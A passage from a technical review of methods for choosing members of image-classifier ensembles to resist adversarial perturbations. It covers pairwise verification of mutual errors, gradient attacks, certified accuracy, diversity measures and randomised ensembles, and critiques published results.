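The procedure starts from agreement points, which are inputs that every network in the ensemble puts in the same class. In the experiments, that class also had to be the right one. Two members $i$ and $j$ have a mutual error at an agreement point $x$ with label $y$ if a single perturbation makes both of them wrong:

$$\exists\,\delta,\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon:\quad F_i(x+\delta)\ne y \ \text{ and }\ F_j(x+\delta)\ne y$$

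The two wrong answers may differ. For instance, one network may classify an altered handwritten 9 as a 2, while the other classifies the same altered image as a 7.

The mutual error score of a pair is the share of the $m$ agreement points at which the pair has a mutual error. A member's uniqueness score is one minus its average mutual error score with the other members of its ensemble $S$, which has $k$ members:

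$$\mathrm{ME}(i,j)=\frac{\#\{\text{agreement points with a mutual error of } i \text{ and } j\}}{m}$$

$$\mathrm{US}_S(i)=1-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\in S,\,j\ne i}\mathrm{ME}(i,j)$$

The toy pool of A, B, C and D from the first section makes a convenient example, with its ten inputs as agreement points. A and B share three errors, B and C share one, C and D share one, and no other pair shares any. In the ensemble of A, B and C, the scores are

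$$\mathrm{US}(A)=1-\tfrac{0.3+0}{2}=0.85,\quad \mathrm{US}(B)=1-\tfrac{0.3+0.1}{2}=0.80,\quad \mathrm{US}(C)=1-\tfrac{0+0.1}{2}=0.95$$

B is the least unique member. D would share no errors with A and one with C, so it would score 0.95 in B's place. Replacing B with D gives the trio A, C and D and raises the accuracy of the vote from 60% to 90%, the best result this pool allows.

To find the mutual errors of real networks, Amir and colleagues combine two networks into one larger network with a shared input and two sets of outputs. They then use the verifier to check whether any allowed input makes both sets of outputs wrong. To save time, they checked only the runner-up, the class that came second on the unaltered image. They could therefore have missed mutual errors involving other classes, so the counts below are lower bounds.

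### The replacement loop

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train $n$ networks and collect $m$ validation images that all of them classify correctly.
2. Pick any $k$ of the networks as the starting ensemble.
3. Compute the mutual error score of every pair in the ensemble with the verifier, and from these the uniqueness scores.
4. Take a member with a low score and work out what score each network outside the ensemble would have in its place.
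5. If the best of these is higher than the old member's score, make the swap and go back to step 3. Otherwise stop.

The loop must end because each swap lowers the total number of mutual errors, counted over all pairs in the ensemble and all agreement points. A swap affects only the pairs that include the swapped member. The new member has a higher uniqueness score than the old one, so it shares fewer errors with the remaining members, and the total falls by at least one. With five members and 200 points, the total starts at 2,000 or less and cannot go below zero, so the loop makes at most 2,000 swaps. It may still miss the best ensemble because it considers changing only one member at a time.

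With only ten networks, the loop doesn't save much work. Scoring the first ensemble of five means verifying 10 pairs, and finding one replacement means verifying 20 more, out of 45 in the pool. Verifying all 45 would be enough to rank all 252 possible ensembles by addition. In a pool of eighty networks, scoring the first ensemble and finding one replacement would take 310 pairs out of 3,160.

The paper then says that reducing the mutual errors improves the ensemble's robust accuracy on the agreement points, but this isn't guaranteed with five members. Suppose P, Q, R, T and U vote on ten agreement points. P and Q share one error, and U shares one with R and two with T, all at different points. No perturbation fools three members, so the vote is robust at all ten points. U has the lowest uniqueness score, 0.925. An outside network W fails at only one point, under the same perturbation that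 fools P and Q, so it would score 0.95 in U's place. The loop therefore replaces U with W, and the total number of mutual errors falls from four to three. But that perturbation now fools three of the five members, so robust accuracy drops to 90%.

The argument also does not cover inputs outside the chosen set. Amir and colleagues chose agreement points, which are easy images by construction, because a joint failure near one is surprising and therefore informative. This set excludes the images on which members already disagree, where Li and colleagues would expect a swap to matter most.

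### Swaps that helped and swaps that hurt

Amir and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ten on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes in the same format). Each network had one hidden layer of 30 ReLUs, and within each dataset the networks differed only because of randomness in training. They split each group of ten arbitrarily into two ensembles of five that average their members' outputs. They used 200 agreement points per dataset and six perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 0.06, and made 12,000 queries to the verifier, Marabou, for each ensemble.

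At 0.06, the MNIST ensembles were robust on almost no images. By comparison, the MNIST networks that Mangal and colleagues trained for certification have a certified accuracy of about 95% at 0.1.

In the first MNIST ensemble, network 2 had the lowest uniqueness score at every perturbation size from 0.02 up. At 0.02, the verifier found 93 mutual errors in the 800 queries that involved it, for a score of 88.4%. Network 2 also had the highest clean accuracy of the five. Among the possible replacements, network 9 scored highest at 0.02 and 0.03, and network 10 from 0.04 up. The authors chose network 9 and tried it in place of network 2 and, separately, network 5, which had the second-lowest score at 0.02.

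They then verified the whole ensembles on 200 random test images. Both new ensembles had higher robust accuracy than the original and stayed robust on nearly all the images where the original was robust. The improvement extended to other digits, even though all 200 agreement points were zeros. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

In a reverse experiment, the second MNIST ensemble was deliberately made worse. Its two most unique members, 9 and 10, were replaced one at a time with network 4, and robust accuracy fell both times.

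The score therefore seems to point in the right direction, but the evidence that it picks the right replacement is weaker. At 0.02, any of the five outside networks would have scored at least 94.4% in place of network 2, and the experiments didn't compare network 9 with a random replacement. The second group of networks may simply have been harder to fool individually. The uniqueness score rewards individual robustness as well as different errors, because a network can't have a mutual error at a point where no allowed perturbation fools it.

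On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy rose after each of two successive swaps, apart from a dip at 0.04 that the paper attributes to time-outs. Two swaps in the opposite direction lowered it. But the agreement points were all coats, and this time robustness on coats did not imply robustness on other clothes. The paper recommends using agreement points with the same mix of labels as the training data.

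The method verifies pairs of members because queries about whole ensembles time out far more often. On MNIST, 35% of the queries about a whole ensemble of five were unresolved after 24 hours. Only about 1% of the pairwise queries reached their two-hour limit, and most took a few seconds. The whole-ensemble results are therefore incomplete. If a time-out counts as a failure, as the explanation for the dip at 0.04 implies, an ensemble can look more robust merely because it is easier to verify.

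Time-outs can instead raise the uniqueness scores, because the formula counts them as no mutual error. At 0.02, only one query in the first MNIST ensemble timed out. At 0.05, network 4 had the highest score, 24.9%, but 51 of its 800 queries were unresolved. If all 51 were mutual errors, its score would be 18.5%, below every score reported for the other four.

### What gradient attacks missed

The authors also built three gradient attacks that search for mutual errors, to see whether a cheaper method would do. Each attack tries to reduce the sum

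$$\sum_{i}\mathrm{ELU}\big(f_i(x)_y-f_i(x)_r\big),\qquad \mathrm{ELU}(z)=\begin{cases}z & z\ge 0\\ e^{z}-1 & z<0\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is a wrong class and the difference is the correct class's lead over it. Once a network gives a wrong answer, its lead is negative and its term levels off, so the attack concentrates on the network that is still right. The weakest attack takes one step towards the runner-up on the original image. Another takes repeated steps towards the same class, and the strongest takes repeated steps towards whichever wrong class is currently closest.

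These are the mutual errors that each method found in 108,000 queries, which covered all 45 pairs in each dataset at 200 points and six sizes:

| Search | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, runner-up | 1,333 | 17,190 | 18,523 |
| Repeated steps, runner-up | 3,886 | 21,245 | 25,131 |
| Repeated steps, closest wrong class | 5,574 | 22,129 | 27,703 |
| Verifier | 16,826 | 33,152 | 49,978 |

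The best attack missed at least 44% of the mutual errors overall and two thirds of them on MNIST. But all three attacks are basic, and the experiments didn't include anything as strong as AutoAttack, which would probably have found more.

For selection, what matters is whether the missed errors change the ranking. The following table gives the average uniqueness of each original ensemble over all members and sizes:

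| Ensemble | Verifier | Strongest attack | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first | 55% | 83.1% | 95.4% |
| MNIST, second | 77% | 92.5% | 97.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, first | 39.6% | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, second | 37.6% | 58.7% | 68.4% |

On MNIST, the strongest attack inflates the first ensemble's score by about 28 points and the second's by about 15. This shrinks the gap between them from 22 points to 9, but the second ensemble stays ahead, as it does with the one-step attack. Undercounting errors reverses the order of two candidates only if the extra inflation of the worse one's score exceeds the true gap. This happens with the one-step attack on Fashion-MNIST, where the first ensemble is two points ahead under the verifier but the attack inflates the second's score by about three points more than the first's. With the strongest attack, the two are practically tied.

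Within the ensembles, the attacks did better than their totals suggest. All three, like the verifier, gave network 2 the lowest score in the first MNIST ensemble at every size from 0.02 up. In the second Fashion-MNIST ensemble, the strongest attack and the verifier agreed on the least unique member at every size except 0.03, where the verifier had a tie, and on the most unique member at every size except 0.05 and 0.06. So a few seconds of gradient attack would have been enough to decide which member to drop. The verifier's extra precision is useful when candidates are close, or when a rule depends on the score itself, such as accepting only ensembles above a fixed uniqueness. Even then, a two-point gap on 200 coat images might not hold on other images.

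A verifier can also make mistakes. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, point out that anyone can check an adversarial input by running the network on it, but a report that no such input exists has to be taken on trust, and that researchers have already found errors in verification tools. They extended Marabou to produce an easily checked proof when it reports that no adversarial input exists. In this selection procedure, a false report of safety would do the same harm as a weak attack, because both miss mutual errors.

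### From pairs of tiny networks to real pools

A pair of these networks has 60 ReLUs and an ensemble of five has 150, compared with 4,804 in the adversarially trained digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues could only partly verify. Verifiers still cannot handle most single networks in a strong CIFAR-10 pool, and a pair is harder. Amir and colleagues planned to try incomplete verifiers, which are faster but would leave some pairs undecided.

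For such a pool, a strong version of the pairwise gradient attack looks like the practical substitute for a formal verifier. The seven networks of Devvrit and colleagues form 21 pairs, so 200 images would take 4,200 attacks, each on two networks. These attacks would search for joint errors directly instead of relying on an attack to transfer, although the attack gap would remain. Pairs are also the right unit for a vote of three, but a vote of five fails only when three members err together. The definitions extend to triples, but ten networks form 120 triples compared with 45 pairs, and each query involves a larger network. Even triples are only a rough guide when the ensemble averages its members' outputs.

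In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023), the same group later used pairwise verification for almost the opposite purpose, to find single networks that work well in unfamiliar conditions. Their pool contained control policies trained by trial and error, such as ones that balance a pole on a moving cart. For each pair, they used a verifier to find the largest difference between the two outputs anywhere in a region of inputs. They then repeatedly removed the quarter of the networks that disagreed most with the rest.

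In the pole-balancing test, this filter reduced 16 networks to three, all among the five that did well on a longer platform. Three random picks would all be among those five less than 2% of the time. The filter is based on the idea that good policies resemble one another while bad ones fail in different ways. Agreement is therefore a good sign when choosing a network to run alone, but an ensemble needs members whose errors differ, and this filter might well remove them.

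### Choosing members by certified accuracy

Certifying each member separately is far easier than verifying several together. Mangal and colleagues show how a weighted vote can inherit its members' certificates. Let $W_c$ be the total weight of the members that predict class $c$ and have a certificate at the input, and $W_0$ the weight of those without one. The vote for class $c$ is provably robust if

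$$W_c > W_0 + W_{c'} \quad\text{for every other class } c'$$

Only members without a certificate can change their predictions within the perturbation set, so in the worst case they all switch to the same rival class.

An optimiser chose the weights automatically by maximising a smooth approximation of the vote's certified accuracy on labelled data. With published networks trained for certification, it typically gave more than 99% of the weight to one network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one such ensemble had a certified accuracy of 52.65%, the same as its best member, while an equal vote had 18.07%. Those networks had been trained in sequence, each on the images its predecessors couldn't certify, so they certified few of the same images. Three networks trained separately on all the data certified too many of the same images. The best of them had a certified accuracy of 46.43%, compared with 43.48%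 for an equal vote and 42.35% for the learned vote. Neither kind of vote beat the best single network in any of the tests.

The disappointing results are partly due to the certificate, which does not distinguish between two members failing under the same perturbation and failing under different ones. In the toy pool, a search for the highest certified accuracy would therefore end in a four-way tie, which pairwise verification breaks.

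A cascade's certificate is invalid, although a cascade appears to avoid the loss. A cascade returns the answer of the first member that has a certificate at the given input. At a slightly altered input, an earlier member may have a certificate for a different class, which changes the answer. An attack by Mangal and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one MNIST cascade to 11.17%, when its supposed certified accuracy was 96.33%. An algorithm that selected members by the cascade's score would therefore maximise a number that is not a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

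Randomised smoothing provides certificates for much larger networks. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most frequent prediction. If the most frequent class has probability at least $p>1/2$ under the noise, no perturbation with Euclidean length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes the result, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Because $p$ is estimated from samples, the certificate holds only with high probability.

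Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, apply this to ensembles of five and weight each member by its certified accuracy $a_i$ on validation images:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

The members were trained on noisy images with soft labels from a teacher network, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with noise of 0.5, the weighted ensemble had a certified accuracy of 23% at radius 1, compared with 15% for a single smoothed network and 20% for the method of *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020). On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, with noise of 0.125, certified accuracy at radius 0.3 was 26% for the weighted ensemble, 13% for the single network and 18% for the 2020 method.

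The weights may contribute little. A member with 50% certified accuracy gets only a quarter more weight than one with 40%, and every member with any certified accuracy stays in the ensemble. In a version of the method where all members trained with the same amount of noise, a geometric median of their outputs, which doesn't use the weights, reached 51% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and noise of 0.25, compared with 47% for the weighted average. Keeping every member can also do harm. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) reports that an ensemble of smoothed networks with uneven performance may do worse than its strongest member at small radii.

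These percentages also can't be compared with robust accuracy at 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length about 1.74. Sadig and colleagues report a certified accuracy of at most 10% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.75.

Selecting by certified accuracy also requires meaningful differences between networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, again without adversarial training. Clean accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Certified accuracy on 100 images at a perturbation size of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

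Much of this difference is probably in how easy the networks are to verify, although Le and Cao treat it as a difference in robustness. Their verifier had five minutes per image, and they counted unresolved images as not certified. Amir and colleagues found near-perfect robustness at 0.01 in ensembles of ordinarily trained MNIST networks, so it would be surprising if nearly half the images had adversarial versions at 0.007. Ranking the ten networks by certified accuracy may therefore mainly select those that are easiest to verify.

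Le and Cao also checked whether the seeds that gave high certified accuracy on the first 50 images did so on the other 50. On MNIST, the correlation between the two halves was at least 0.966, so the best network on one half would very likely do well on the other. For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 depending on the perturbation size. Sampling noise could explain a good part of the weaker correlation, because each half had only 50 images and the Mars networks differed much less from one another, mostly with a standard deviation of about six points.

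## Choosing members by clean accuracy and disagreement

The methods described so far use most of their computation to attack or verify networks. Choosing members using only their answers on unaltered images takes much less computation, on the theory that networks that make different mistakes on these images will also be hard to fool together. The two main studies of this approach used networks without adversarial training, so their figures don't apply to pools of adversarially trained networks.

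### A search through one shared network

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling*, searched for three network designs, or architectures, that classify well when their outputs are averaged. They started from about $10^{25}$ untrained designs instead of a pool of finished models. The search has four steps:

1. Train one shared network, called a supernet, that contains every candidate as a path through it. Each training step picks one candidate at random and updates only the weights on its path. Afterwards, any candidate can borrow its weights from the supernet.
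2. Fit a probability distribution over the candidates, using images held back from the first step, so that designs with a low loss get a high probability.
3. Draw five trios from this distribution.
4. Compute each trio's loss on the held-back images with the borrowed weights, and keep the trio with the lowest loss.

The three winning designs are then trained separately from scratch.

In the second step, the distribution $p_\alpha$ maximises

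$$\mathbb{E}_{A\sim p_\alpha}\big[\log p(D\mid A)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[p_\alpha(A)\,\|\,p(A)\big]$$

The first term rewards designs $A$ that fit the held-back data $D$. The second penalises moving away from the uniform distribution $p(A)$, which discourages putting all the probability on one design.

The third step has two versions. One simply draws three designs independently. The other, SVGD-RD, places three points in a continuous version of the design space and moves them repeatedly. For the kernel that Shu and colleagues used, their update simplifies to

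$$x_i \leftarrow x_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\Big[k(x_j,x_i)\,\nabla_{x_j}\log p(x_j)+(1+\delta)\,\nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x_i)\Big]$$

where $k$ is close to 1 for neighbouring points and falls towards 0 with distance. The first term pulls the points towards probable designs, and the second pushes them apart. A larger $\delta$ means a stronger push. At $\delta=-1$ the push disappears, and below that the points attract each other. The authors tuned $\delta$ between −2 and 1, so the search could even favour similar designs.

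The push separates designs, which need not separate their predictions. To connect probability with diversity, the authors use the inequality

$$\|f_{A_1}-f_{A_2}\|_2\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,\big|L(f_{A_1})-L(f_{A_2})\big|$$

where $\gamma$ limits how fast the loss $L$ can change. This guarantees different predictions only for networks with different losses. For two equally good networks the bound is zero, however much they disagree, and those are the networks one would most like to combine.

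The final selection is also unreliable. When ten designs were trained separately to check the supernet's estimates, the rank correlation between estimated and true performance was 0.65 for single networks, 0.33 for groups of three and −0.12 for groups of seven. Only 20% of the groups of three with estimates in the top 30% were truly in the top 30%, compared with 30% for a random ranking. Most of the useful selection probably happens in the sampling step.

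On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the SVGD-RD trio had an error of 2.36%. An ensemble of three networks that shared the DARTS design but started from different random weights had 2.42%. NES-RS, an earlier search that trains 50 random designs and picks members greedily, had 2.50%. NES-RS is closer to selection from a pool than SVGD-RD is, and its search took 0.7 GPU days, compared with 0.2 for SVGD-RD.

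### An attack on one member at a time

Shu and colleagues also tested their ensembles against attacks. These are their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, with the difference between the two accuracies added:

| Ensemble of three | Attacked member alone | Whole ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet, three copies | 21.35% | 45.51% | 24.16 |
| DARTS, three copies | 29.97% | 49.67% | 19.70 |
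| ENAS, three copies | 31.71% | 50.96% | 19.25 |
| NES-RS | 35.00% | 53.80% | 18.80 |
| Bayesian search, independent draws | 36.02% | 56.90% | 20.88 |
| Bayesian search, SVGD-RD | 37.55% | 57.15% | 19.60 |

The selected trio scores highest, but the attacker saw only one member at a time. Each of three rounds attacked a different member and tested the whole ensemble on the altered images, and the results were then averaged. The 57.15% therefore measures how often an attack on one member fails to transfer to the average of all three. The test was designed for a developer who publishes one member and keeps the others secret. It is reasonable for that situation, but measuring worst-case accuracy requires an attack on the ensemble's combined output.

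Even combining the three rounds already run could give a much lower accuracy. Each left about 43% of the images misclassified. If these were the same images every time, the combined accuracy would stay near 57%, but if they differed enough, every image could be misclassified in at least one round. The averages aren't enough to determine how many images were.

The size of the perturbations is also a problem. For PGD and a one-step attack, the appendix gives a limit of 0.01 per pixel value, less than a third of the usual 8/255. For AutoAttack, it refers only to Croce and Hein's configuration and gives no size. The appendix also describes 600 passes of ordinary training for each member, with no adversarial training. As Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, a strong attack easily brings such networks to nearly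 zero accuracy. A single member's accuracy of 37.55% under attack suggests that the perturbations were very small or that the attack worked poorly. The 57.15% is barely comparable with the 59.84% of Devvrit and colleagues' best trio, although the figures look close.

The last column of the table also casts doubt on the role of diversity. The SVGD-RD trio beat the three ENAS copies by 6.2 points, but its members were already 5.8 points better on their own. Both ensembles improved on the attacked member by about the same amount. So the search seems to have found designs that were individually harder to fool, but there is little sign that they complemented one another better than copies of one design did. Under PGD, the selected trio scored lower than the ENAS copies, at 85.37% compared with 86.57%.

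### Pruning by focal diversity

In the second study, *Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity*, Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023) started with an ensemble of ten ordinarily trained networks and tried to replace it with a smaller, more accurate one. Their measure takes each member in turn as the focal model and checks how often the other members fail on the images that the focal model gets wrong.

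Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gives the formula for a version that later work applied to language models. Let $F_q$ be the number of the $k$ members that fail on input $q$. For focal member $i$, with both averages taken over the inputs it gets wrong,

$$P_1=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{F_q}{k}\Big],\qquad P_2=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{F_q(F_q-1)}{k(k-1)}\Big],\qquad \rho_i=1-\frac{P_2}{P_1}$$

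The score $\rho_i$ is 1 if the member always fails alone and 0 if all the others always fail with it. Suppose a member of a trio gets ten images wrong: six alone, three with one other member and one with both. Then $P_1=0.5$, $P_2=0.2$ and $\rho_i=0.6$. Focal diversity is the average of these scores over the members. Before averaging, Wu, Chow and colleagues rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 among teams of the same size that contain the focal model. They also give more accurate members more weight.

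The pruning then works upwards from pairs:

1. Score all pairs and discard the least diverse 10%.
2. Form all teams with one more member, leaving out any that contain a discarded team.
3. Score the remaining teams and again discard the least diverse 10%.
4. Repeat until the teams reach the desired size.

The shortcut relies on larger teams tending to have low diversity when the smaller teams inside them do. This tendency has been observed, but there is no proof that it always holds.

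For teams of up to five from the ten CIFAR-10 networks, the procedure scored 253 of the 627 possible teams and took 0.62 seconds. All 37 five-member teams it kept were at least as accurate as the full ensemble of ten, which had 96.33% accuracy. About 70 five-member teams met that standard, so the procedure found roughly half of them. But the standard was low, since the best single network had 96.68% accuracy.

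Sorting the pool by clean accuracy, without any diversity measure, would also have produced the study's best reported teams on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST. The CIFAR-10 team consists of the four most accurate networks and reached 97.15%. The ImageNet team consists of the five most accurate networks and reached 80.77%. The MNIST team consists of the three most accurate models.

Conventional diversity measures did worse because they can give high scores to weak members. When the same pruning procedure used one of these measures on CIFAR-10, the three highest-scoring teams of four had accuracies between 95.63% and 96.18%, all below the full ensemble's.

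Kim's audit helps explain why. It covers five diversity measures, including focal diversity, on language models that vote on ordinary questions. One measure is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. This equals twice their average error rate minus the share that both get wrong, so a pair can score as diverse just by being inaccurate. Across teams of three, the rank correlation between this measure and the average error rate was at least 0.967 on all three sets of questions. On the two multiple-choice tests, voting made only 9.95% and 4.68% of teams more accurate than their strongest member.

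### What the robustness theorem proves

Wu, Chow and colleagues also present a theorem about robustness. For an input $x_0$ that a network puts in class $c$, they define

$$R=\min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{\max_x\|\nabla(f_c(x)-f_j(x))\|_q}$$

The numerator is the lead of class $c$ over class $j$, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. If the attacker has a limit per pixel, $q$ is 1. No perturbation of size $R$ or less can change the prediction. The theorem shows that an ensemble that averages its members' outputs has an $R$ at least as large as the smallest $R$ among its members.

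The ensemble's guarantee is no worse than its weakest member's. Suppose one member has a lead of 0.2 that shrinks at a rate of at most 20, and another has a lead of 0.8 that shrinks at a rate of at most 10. Their values of $R$ are 0.01 and 0.08. Averaging the two members gives a lead of 0.5 that shrinks at a rate of at most 15, so the ensemble's $R$ is at least 0.033. This is higher than the first member's $R$ but may be less than half the second's.

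The theorem holds for any set of members, including identical copies, and focal diversity does not appear in it. Differences between members can help by reducing the denominator. If the two gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, and the rate falls below 15. But focal diversity counts wrong answers and doesn't measure gradients. $R$ is only a lower bound on the safe distance, so a larger $R$ doesn't prove that a network is harder to fool. The experiments measure clean accuracy and running costs and include no attacks, although the paper describes the ensembles its method finds as highly robust.

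### When clean disagreement can predict joint failure

When three models vote on a fixed set of inputs, the accuracy of the majority vote depends only on the errors they share. It equals $1-3D+2F$, where $D$ is the share of inputs that both members of a pair get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and $F$ is the share that all three get wrong. But an attacker chooses the inputs after studying the members, so values of $D$ and $F$ measured on unaltered images no longer apply. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) notes that researchers developed and tested the classic diversity measures on harmless inputs, under assumptions that fail under attack.

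Suppose all four models in the toy pool of A, B, C and D classify all ten unaltered inputs correctly. No two of them ever disagree, so any measure based on clean answers gives every trio the same score, yet the trios' robust accuracies range from 60% to 90%. Real pools without adversarial training come close to this situation. In Shu and colleagues' SVGD-RD trio, two members disagreed on an average of 2.27% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 2.08% for the DARTS copies. From that difference of about 19 images in 10,000, we can infer very little about how the networks behave near the other images. Adversarially trained networks make more clean errors, so the measures at least have more errors to compare.

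*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the chance of a majority vote failing decreases exponentially with the number of members if their failures on the altered input are independent. A second theorem gives similar bounds for weakly correlated failures. Choosing members that disagree on unaltered images does not guarantee either condition, even if their errors on those images are independent, because an attacker who targets the vote looks for a perturbation that makes the members fail together.

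*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) argues that it is harder to find one input that fools several members when the gradients of their losses are less aligned. Gradient alignment is closer to the cause of members being fooled together than disagreement on unaltered images is. Two networks can give the same answer on every unaltered image and still have unrelated gradients, or they can disagree on many images and share a direction in which both are easy to fool.

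Clean disagreement can still be useful if both kinds of error have a common cause. Networks that rely on the same misleading features may misclassify the same unaltered images and also fall for the same perturbations. (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues use different features for each member in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), but they train new members instead of choosing from existing ones.)

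Hwang and colleagues measured how closely attack transfer is linked to the benefit of ensembling among 69 ordinarily trained ImageNet networks. For each of the 2,346 pairs, they measured transfer by attacking each network with PGD and counting how often the altered images fooled the other. They then averaged the pair's outputs and measured how far this reduced the error on clean images. The correlation between transfer and error reduction was −0.32. Pairs with less transfer tended to have larger error reductions, but transfer accounts for only about 10% of the variation. They also report a positive correlation between transfer and shared clean errors.

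This is some evidence that clean errors carry information about attacks, but the study didn't test selection, because it measured transfer between single networks and didn't attack any ensemble's combined output. A direct test would compare the clean disagreement of every possible trio in a pool of adversarially trained networks with the trio's accuracy under an attack on all its members. Devvrit and colleagues' 35 trios would have been enough for a first attempt.

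Hwang and colleagues' results suggest looking for dissimilar members among networks with different architectures or training regimes. Converted from the paper's logarithmic scale, typical transfer rates were about 69% between ResNet-50 networks with different random starting weights, 26% between those with different training regimes, and 15% between different architectures. The most important architectural difference was the basic type, such as convolutional network or transformer. All of Shu and colleagues' candidates were built from similar convolutional cells, which may be why the selected designs complemented one another no better than copies did. In a separate check, changing the adversarial training method made about as much difference as changing the training regime. This is consistent with Devvrit and colleagues' results, in which the angles between perturbations were mostly smaller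 for networks trained by the same method.

*Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) used kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, to form diverse teams. The best team did better on average over 12 attacks than one picked at random from three such teams. A choice among only three teams is weak evidence for using kappa to rank a large pool.

Clean accuracy is a more promising guide than disagreement, at least to the strength of individual members. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained 6,466 architectures by the same method. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 0.985. A local search using only clean accuracy found networks that averaged 47.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 48.1% when the same search used PGD results. The best architecture in the collection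 had 48.2%.

The correlation is so high partly because the collection includes some very poor designs, and the two rankings differ more near the top. The correlation also depends on the training. In an earlier collection of the same architectures without adversarial training, clean and PGD accuracy had a correlation of only 0.322. PGD accuracy in that collection had a correlation of just 0.382 with PGD accuracy after adversarial training, so Shu and colleagues' ranking of designs might be quite different in a robust pool. If the pool mixes training methods, higher clean accuracy may even go with lower robustness, since methods such as TRADES can sacrifice some clean accuracy for robustness.

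### Successive halving for large pools

If clean results are not enough to choose an ensemble, candidates must also be tested under attack. When the pool is large, successive halving can limit the number of attacks run on poor candidates. It gives every candidate a small test, drops the worse half, tests the rest more thoroughly and repeats.

Boldyrev, Ratnikov and Sheveley (2025), in *Approach to Finding a Robust Deep Learning Model*, used it to choose one model from 6,912 combinations of architecture and training settings for estimating the energy of photons from the signals they leave in a particle detector. "Robust" here means that the loss stays similar when the training sample and starting weights change, not that the model resists adversarial inputs. A model that always gives the same answer would be robust in this sense, so they selected on average loss instead of stability alone.

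They trained each model once and dropped those whose loss was more than 20% above that of a simple baseline. In every later step, they trained each surviving model again with a new sample and new starting weights, averaged its losses so far, and removed the worse half. After 12 steps, one model was left. They then trained it and the best model of a simpler type 50 more times each. The total was 41,567 trainings, compared with 345,600 for training every model 50 times. (Halving 6,912 models at every step should take fewer than 14,000 trainings, so the total is higher than the description implies.)

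For ensembles, the candidates would have to be whole sets of members, because halving the pool by individual robust accuracy would remove D first in the toy example, even though D belongs to the best trio. Attacks on each set's combined output, using more images each time, would replace the repeated trainings.

A pool of twenty models contains 15,504 possible sets of five. One could attack each set on 100 images, keep the better half, double the number of images and repeat. The seventh round would use 6,400 images per set and leave 121 sets. Each round would take about 1.55 million attacks, or roughly 11 million in total, compared with 155 million for attacking every set on 10,000 images.

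The first round is the riskiest because, with 100 images, the standard error of a set's accuracy is about five points, far more than the gaps between the best trios in the 2020 study. Using the same images for every set would remove some of this noise, and a good set only needs to finish in the top half. But if most sets have similar accuracy, the best one could easily be eliminated. A weak attack in the early rounds would also favour sets whose weaknesses it tends to miss, and using more images would not remove this bias.

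## Choosing how often each member is used in a randomised ensemble

Most of the procedures described so far decide only whether a model is in the ensemble. A randomised ensemble also needs a probability of drawing each member. Choosing these probabilities selects the members too, because a model with probability zero is never used. Each prediction runs only one network, so a large ensemble is no slower at prediction time than a small one.

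An earlier randomised ensemble had turned out to be much weaker than its published results suggested. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out when choosing members at random improves worst-case accuracy and how to find the best probability of choosing each member.

### The randomised pair of 2020

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treated robustness as a game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks perturbations. The attacker incurs a small penalty for changing an input, so it doesn't change inputs it can't get misclassified. The paper proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee in this game.

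They then built such a mixture from two networks. They trained the first with ordinary adversarial training and the second only on adversarial inputs made for the first, so that a perturbation that fools the first would usually not fool the second. On CIFAR-10, they reported 55% accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to the random draw, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, rebuilt the pair with a nine-layer convolutional network. Under an attack that averaged the two networks' logits, which they attribute to Pinot and colleagues, it kept 60.72% accuracy. But a randomised ensemble never averages logits, and one network's logits can be much larger than the other's. Zhang and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities instead, and ran PGD on

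$$-\log\big(w\,q_1(x+\delta)_y+(1-w)\,q_2(x+\delta)_y\big)$$

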